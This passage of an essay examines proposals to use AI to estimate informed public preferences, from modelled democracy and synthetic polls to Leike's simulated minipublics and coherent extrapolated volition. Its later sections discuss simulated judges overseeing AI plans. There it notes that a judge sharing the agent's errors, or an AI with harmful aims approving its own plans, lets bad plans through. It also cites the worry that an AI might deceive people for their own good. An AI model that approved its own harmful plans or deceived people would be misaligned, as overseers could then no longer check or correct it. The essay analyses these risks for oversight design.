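Lazar and Manuali see a better role for language models in informal public debate. Models could help people find reliable information, translate or simplify official documents, rank social media posts in less divisive ways, and answer conspiracy theories with arguments suited to each person. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* similarly argues that AI should help citizens express their views and understand one another, but not speak for them.

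If this worked, people would develop informed preferences themselves, and nobody would have to estimate them. But it requires effort from citizens, and Lazar and Manuali themselves point out that voters' unwillingness to spend time on deliberation limits it more than a shortage of moderators does. A supporter of modelled democracy could fairly say that these tools would mostly be used by people who already follow politics.

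### How parties and voters would respond

Under modelled democracy, parties would try to win the votes that the model estimates. Ahlstrom-Vij considers this an advantage because movements that rely on ignorance would get less attention, and over several elections parties would offer policies that suit a better-informed public.

But parties would have little reason to talk to anyone except the well-informed members of each group. In the example above, persuading a top scorer adds two and a half votes to a party's total, while persuading a bottom scorer reduces its total. If well-informed people differ from the rest of their group in ways the model misses, the party would serve the wrong interests and still win.

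Voters might also see less reason to learn, since the model would correct their mistakes for them. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that they have little reason now, because one vote almost never changes an election. He adds that people who accept that their informed preferences are their real ones have a new reason to learn, which is to find out what they want. The first reply is convincing, but the second is less so, because people already have that reason and most do not act on it. The method also depends on some people continuing to inform themselves, since otherwise the statisticians would have few informed voters to learn from.

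Voters would have a strong reason to learn the quiz answers, though. A party could give its supporters a sheet listing the names of foreign leaders and the powers of each branch of government, so that their preferences would get more weight. With interviews spread over weeks, the questions would almost certainly leak. Scores would then partly measure how well each party had coached its supporters, and setting everyone's knowledge to the maximum would move the result towards the party that had coached them best.

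The people who choose the quiz and the traits in the model would have great power. Adding one trait halved the information effect in Ahlstrom-Vij's referendum calculation, and a change of that size could decide a close election. An independent commission could set the rules in advance, but parties could use old surveys to work out which rules favour them and lobby for those, much as they now fight over electoral district boundaries. Averaging several models would reduce the influence of any single choice, but parties would then fight over which models to include.

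If the system used language models, their developers would share this power. Gudiño-Rosero thinks competition offers some protection, since citizens who choose their own agents can switch from a provider they distrust to another. They could not switch if an electoral authority chose one model for everybody.

### Use by governments and campaigns

In 2025, Washington, D.C.'s technology office deployed Deliberation.io, a platform that Anthis and colleagues cite as an example of AI supporting public discussion. The platform helps real people discuss issues rather than simulating a public.

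Political campaigns are closer to using simulated citizens. Karpas interviewed Claudio Novelli, whose paper *Fake Plastic Voters* examines when parties can use simulated focus groups. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an opinion piece in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, accepts that simulated respondents may make some useful predictions but stresses that they are fundamentally different from people.

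Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) compared simulated polls with real ones in 14 Senate races. The simulated polls typically missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, while averages of real polls from the same day missed it by 6.4. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. The comparison also tested predictions of actual votes, including those based on mistakes, so even perfect predictions would not have shown that the simulations could estimate informed preferences.

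Gudiño-Rosero cites a 2019 survey of eight European countries in which a quarter of respondents favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. Voters have had a few chances to give an AI system formal power, but support in elections has been weaker. In Tama, a Japanese city of about 150,000 people, a candidate campaigning as the "AI Mayor" won 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022.

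None of these examples estimates what people would prefer if they were informed. A campaign that tested its messages on simulated voters would come closer, because it would predict how people respond to information. But it would choose the information that wins votes and leave out anything that might lead voters to support the other side.

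## Proposals to steer and oversee AI systems by simulated public judgement

AI developers have to decide how their systems should behave when reasonable people disagree. Today that includes whether a chatbot should tell a racist joke and what it should say about abortion. Future systems may help decide which drugs are safe to approve. Leike (2023), in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, points out that technology companies mostly make these choices on their own, and warns that commercial incentives will settle them if nobody sets up a better process. (Jan Leike then worked on alignment at OpenAI.)

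Asking the public about every case is impractical. A reasonably representative minipublic costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months, while training an AI system can involve millions of judgements about values. The public could help write general principles but could not deliberate on every example a developer uses to teach a model those principles. Some questions also require expertise most people lack, or information a company can't publish. Several proposals would therefore have AI estimate what an informed public would decide.

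### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) makes the most ambitious proposal of this kind, for an AI far more capable than people. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky's AI would work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. It would act only where these wishes agreed. Fred's choice of box B is an informed preference, but the full proposal also requires estimating what people would want if their values and abilities were different, so the objections to full-information accounts of a person's good apply to it strongly.

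Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one of 60%. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects that the proposal assumes humanity has a hidden common goal for the AI to discover. Yudkowsky's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, requires less agreement. If people all want not to be killed by an AI but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect them and not interfere with the toppings. Yudkowsky also thinks the proposal is much too difficult to attempt with the first advanced AI.

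### Leike's simulated minipublics

Leike describes his own proposal as a concrete step towards Yudkowsky's goal that developers could take with existing language models. It has four steps:

1. The developer collects questions about values, such as how a chatbot should answer a politically sensitive prompt, and leaves out purely factual ones.
2. People from varied backgrounds deliberate on these questions. Each person first writes a page or two about the experiences and beliefs that shape their views. AI assistants write a neutral briefing, answer questions and suggest compromises, but the people make the value judgements. The developer records the discussions and decisions.
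3. The developer fine-tunes a language model on these records, so that it imitates each participant when given that person's background.
4. When a new question comes up, copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate on it, and the system combines their views into one answer.

Leike imagines a button beside each ChatGPT answer that lets a user contest it by starting a simulated minipublic on whether the answer was appropriate. The user could read or join the discussion. If the minipublic disagreed with ChatGPT, the user could send the case to human reviewers for use in training.

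An ordinary vote among the simulated participants tends to ignore minorities who care a lot, so Leike also considers quadratic voting, in which casting $n$ votes on a question costs $n^2$ credits. If 60 people each spend 1 credit against a proposal and 10 people each spend 49 credits for it, the 10 win by 70 votes to 60. A simulation can prevent the secret vote trading that might occur among real voters, but the model would have to estimate how strongly people feel as well as what they want.

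Leike claims that the process would be fast and cheap. He estimates that a dollar's worth of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 could simulate a deliberation that would take people tens of hours. He also argues that it would be fairly transparent, because anyone could read the discussions, add a participant with their own background, or rerun the process with a different voting rule. The system could also use private or highly technical information that a company could not show to many people.

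He concedes a good deal too. Most people would take no part, and those recorded in step 2 would have far more influence than everyone else. The process relies on technology that few people understand, and if it goes wrong there is nobody to blame. Models pick up stereotypes from their training data, and a democratic process can still produce a bad result. (Leike's example is the online vote that chose "Boaty McBoatface" as the name of a British research ship.)

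Leike also says it is technically hard to simulate people learning about a subject and changing their minds. This now looks like the most serious weakness of his proposal, because simulated citizens matched the results of real deliberative polls in Dallas and South Korea so poorly. Those tests used models that had not learned from records of deliberation, so they do not show that his version would fail. He suggests two useful checks: asking the recorded participants how well the model represents them, and comparing simulated decisions with those of real minipublics. He considers the second closest to what matters, but also the most expensive.

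Leike would like the simulated participants to be smarter and better informed than the people they imitate, but he notes that people's values tend to change as they become more educated. He suggests eventually replacing each participant with an AI that is much smarter than that person but shares their values. That reduces the problem of aligning AI with society to aligning one AI with one person, which someone would still have to solve first.

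### Whose values an AI should follow

In Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares Leike's proposal with other answers to whose wishes an AI should put first. If powerful AI systems put their developer first, the company or its chief executive might rule the world. Putting the government first could give a president similar power. An AI that did what it considered most ethical would probably favour the values of upper-class Westerners, because they wrote most of the moral philosophy in its training data. It might also adopt an unusual moral theory that everyone else would have to live with.

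A simulated jury of ordinary people compares well with the alternatives because, at least in theory, it gives no organisation unlimited power. Alexander worries that it would tie the whole future to the opinions of a dozen average people from 2025, who might not agree to let anyone update the jury. Leike would address this by recording new deliberations as people's views change, which works only if the simulated jury has no say in whether it is updated.

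Alexander also suspects that a company would handpick its jury if ordinary people reached a conclusion it disliked, for instance about transgender people's pronouns. This seems the harder objection to answer, because somebody in Leike's proposal still has to choose the questions, participants and voting rule. A developer that controls all three keeps much of the power the process was supposed to share. An outside body could make these choices, but the developer would have to agree to accept the results.

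A developer could also skip the jury and tell a language model to work out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition and act on it, an option Alexander mentions half-jokingly. This amounts to a trustee prediction for the whole species, and nothing would stop the model from filling gaps in the prediction with its default stance.

### Asking real people

Developers can use AI to help real people agree, rather than to simulate them. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues trained a DeepMind model to write statements that people with different views could accept. As The Decoder explains in *Deepmind's new language model makes compromises*, a second model learned to predict each person's preferences. The system then wrote 16 statements on a question, such as whether to tax unhealthy food, and chose the one with the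 highest predicted average rating.

A later DeepMind system, the Habermas Machine, gives participants more control. According to the blog post *Habermas Machine*, participants vote on four AI-drafted statements, criticise the winner, and vote on revised versions. But the system first holds a simulated election to decide which drafts they see. In *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, Pearce quotes a warning from the academics Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg that changing the model's parameters would change which statements it selects. Participants can still vote down a poor draft, a protection that a fully simulated minipublic lacks, but they can choose only among the drafts the system shows them.

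The public can also contribute directly to a model's written principles. In 2023, Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* project gathered public input on such principles through Polis, an online platform that governments have used for consultations. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) suggests that Leike's proposal influenced this line of work.

Deliberative forums, such as the one on chatbot behaviour that Hewitt and colleagues used to evaluate language models, measure informed opinion more directly. Their main limitation is that a forum can cover only a few dozen proposals, while a chatbot may need guidance on a new question in every conversation.

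### What the laboratories did in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI also had a language model rank the answers by applying the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI considered changes to the Model Spec based on these disagreements, adopted some, and put off or rejected others.

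The participants reported their preferences without receiving a balanced briefing or deliberating, so these were not informed preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each answer without weighing one principle against another. Someone might want a chatbot to write erotica, for example, without having considered children's safety. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

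*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used the same group to find out why people preferred some answers to others. Participants rated and wrote criteria for a good answer to each prompt, and the researchers turned these criteria into a score, which they tested on new answers with 982 people. As with opinion surveys, the group was easier to predict than any particular person. The score matched the group's overall ranking for about 75% of pairs of answers, and an individual's preference a little over 60% of the time.

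The researchers also made a shorter list of up to four compatible criteria for each prompt, which they say often reflects the group's dominant views. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, avoiding religious commentary and including relevant Islamic context both have positive ratings in the full list. Neither criterion is in the short list, so a developer who saw only that list would not know about the conflict.

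Anthropic relied more on its own staff. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have, and lists several Claude models among its authors. Willison (2026) counts 15 outside reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, notes that the document makes Anthropic's own "legitimate decision-making processes" the final authority. In March 2026, the company also published interviews with nearly 81,000 Claude users about their hopes and fears for AI, according to its *Societal Impacts* page. The interviews may influence the company's decisions but don't give users a vote.

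Of these companies, Google DeepMind came closest to simulated public judgement. In a joint study with the University of Chicago, Anthis and colleagues had AI agents speak for people in discussions of AI safety budgets. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and recommend using such agents to amplify human input, not replace it. None of these companies has published an account of using simulated informed judgement to decide how its released models behave.

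### When the judge shares the errors

A simulated minipublic could also help oversee a deployed AI system by reviewing its plans and blocking those that an informed public would reject. This works badly if the simulation and the system make the same mistakes, which is likely if both rely on the same language model.

Suppose an AI agent proposes 1,000 plans, and an informed public would reject 100 of them. A simulated minipublic approves the 900 good plans and rejects 80% of the bad ones, so 20 bad plans get through. If the simulation relies on the same mistaken assumption that led the agent to propose 60 of the bad plans, it approves all 60. If it still rejects 80% of the other 40, a total of 68 bad plans get through. Its accuracy falls only from 98% to about 93%, but it lets through more than three times as many bad plans. A simulation that approved everything would still be right 90% of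 the time. High average agreement with the public is therefore weak evidence that a simulation can oversee an AI system, and it is more important to test whether the simulation catches the system's errors.

OpenAI's study has a milder version of the same problem. The model that applied the Model Spec had already been trained on data about human preferences, and OpenAI says this probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules. Some of the 80% agreement may reflect that training rather than the text of the rules. OpenAI also tried an automated process in which one model proposed changes to the rules and the same ranking model tested them, so if the ranking model misread the rules, that could have affected which changes looked like improvements.

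A model can sometimes judge its own behaviour well, because it may understand a written rule before it reliably follows it. Alexander compares this to the occultist Aleister Crowley, who tried to give up the word "I" by cutting himself with a razor whenever he said it. This worked because Crowley could always tell when he had said it. But no rule that clear exists for what an informed public would accept. A model that is wrong about that may propose a bad plan and then approve it because of the same mistake.

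Using a judge from a different developer should help, especially with faults that come from one company's training. It would also make it harder for a system with harmful aims to approve its own plans. But models from different companies can still all be wrong, as they were in the Korean reactor test.

### Questions beyond human experience

Leike's method needs records of people deliberating on similar questions. Such records may not exist for some future questions, because nobody understands the choice well enough to deliberate on it. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what code Fred would want an AI to have. Fred would need years of education to answer, and different versions of him would probably give different answers. A model could produce an answer for Fred in seconds, but nobody could check it against what he would have concluded.

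Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, a subject on which few people have settled opinions. The discussions produced some sensible ideas, such as requiring human approval for high-stakes actions and protecting agents that report others' misconduct. But every discussion ended at the earliest possible point because the agents already agreed, and the simulated people they represented were easily satisfied. The researchers got real disagreement only after they switched the task to dividing a fixed budget. A quick consensus among simulated citizens on an unfamiliar question is therefore little evidence that real people would agree.

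Yudkowsky's best reply is to demand much less certainty for stopping an action than for starting one. Someone who doesn't know what a solar system is would still not want an AI to fill it with paperclips. When people's extrapolated wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, Yudkowsky's AI would leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut itself down. A simulated minipublic could likewise have the power to delay an unfamiliar plan but not to approve one. This is safer in most cases, though delay can also do harm, for instance by holding up a drug that would save lives.

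### Checks by real people

Leike recommends regularly checking a sample of the simulated decisions with real people, but a small sample is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate. If real minipublics agree with all 20 of a random sample of decisions, the simulation could still be wrong about 14% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that it is wrong less than 1% of the time takes about 300 agreements with no disagreements, which would cost $90 million at $300,000 per question.

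One minipublic can consider many questions. Participants in Dallas rated 47 proposals in a weekend, so seven similar events could cover more than 300 decisions, though each decision would get little attention and answers from the same group would not be fully independent. Developers should also choose some cases because they are important or because independent models give different answers. They still need the random sample, since it can reveal errors that all the models share.

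Some rules could stay outside the simulation's control. *Position* (2026) points out that an AI following humanity's extrapolated wishes would deceive people for their own good if it concluded that their idealised selves would endorse it. The paper proposes making honesty, accuracy, competence and predictable rules a minimum that no estimate of people's wishes can override. Honesty is especially important for oversight, because people can't check a system that is allowed to mislead them.

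People also need the power to overrule the simulation, but they may be tempted to use it to enforce the views they already hold. In his later account, Yudkowsky imagines ancient Greeks who build an AI to follow their extrapolated wishes and are horrified to find that its plans include no glorious deaths in battle. They may put the deaths back if they can change the plans, but if they can't see the plans at all, they won't notice when the AI has gone badly wrong. One of his suggestions is to let a single person see the result and say only "proceed" or "stop".

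A similar limit could work for simulated minipublics. Human overseers could block a decision, but would then have to send the question to a real minipublic instead of substituting their own answer. The real participants could read the simulation's arguments before deciding. If they still disagreed with the simulation, their decision should stand because, as Yudkowsky argued in 2004, nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following someone's true wishes while that person protests.
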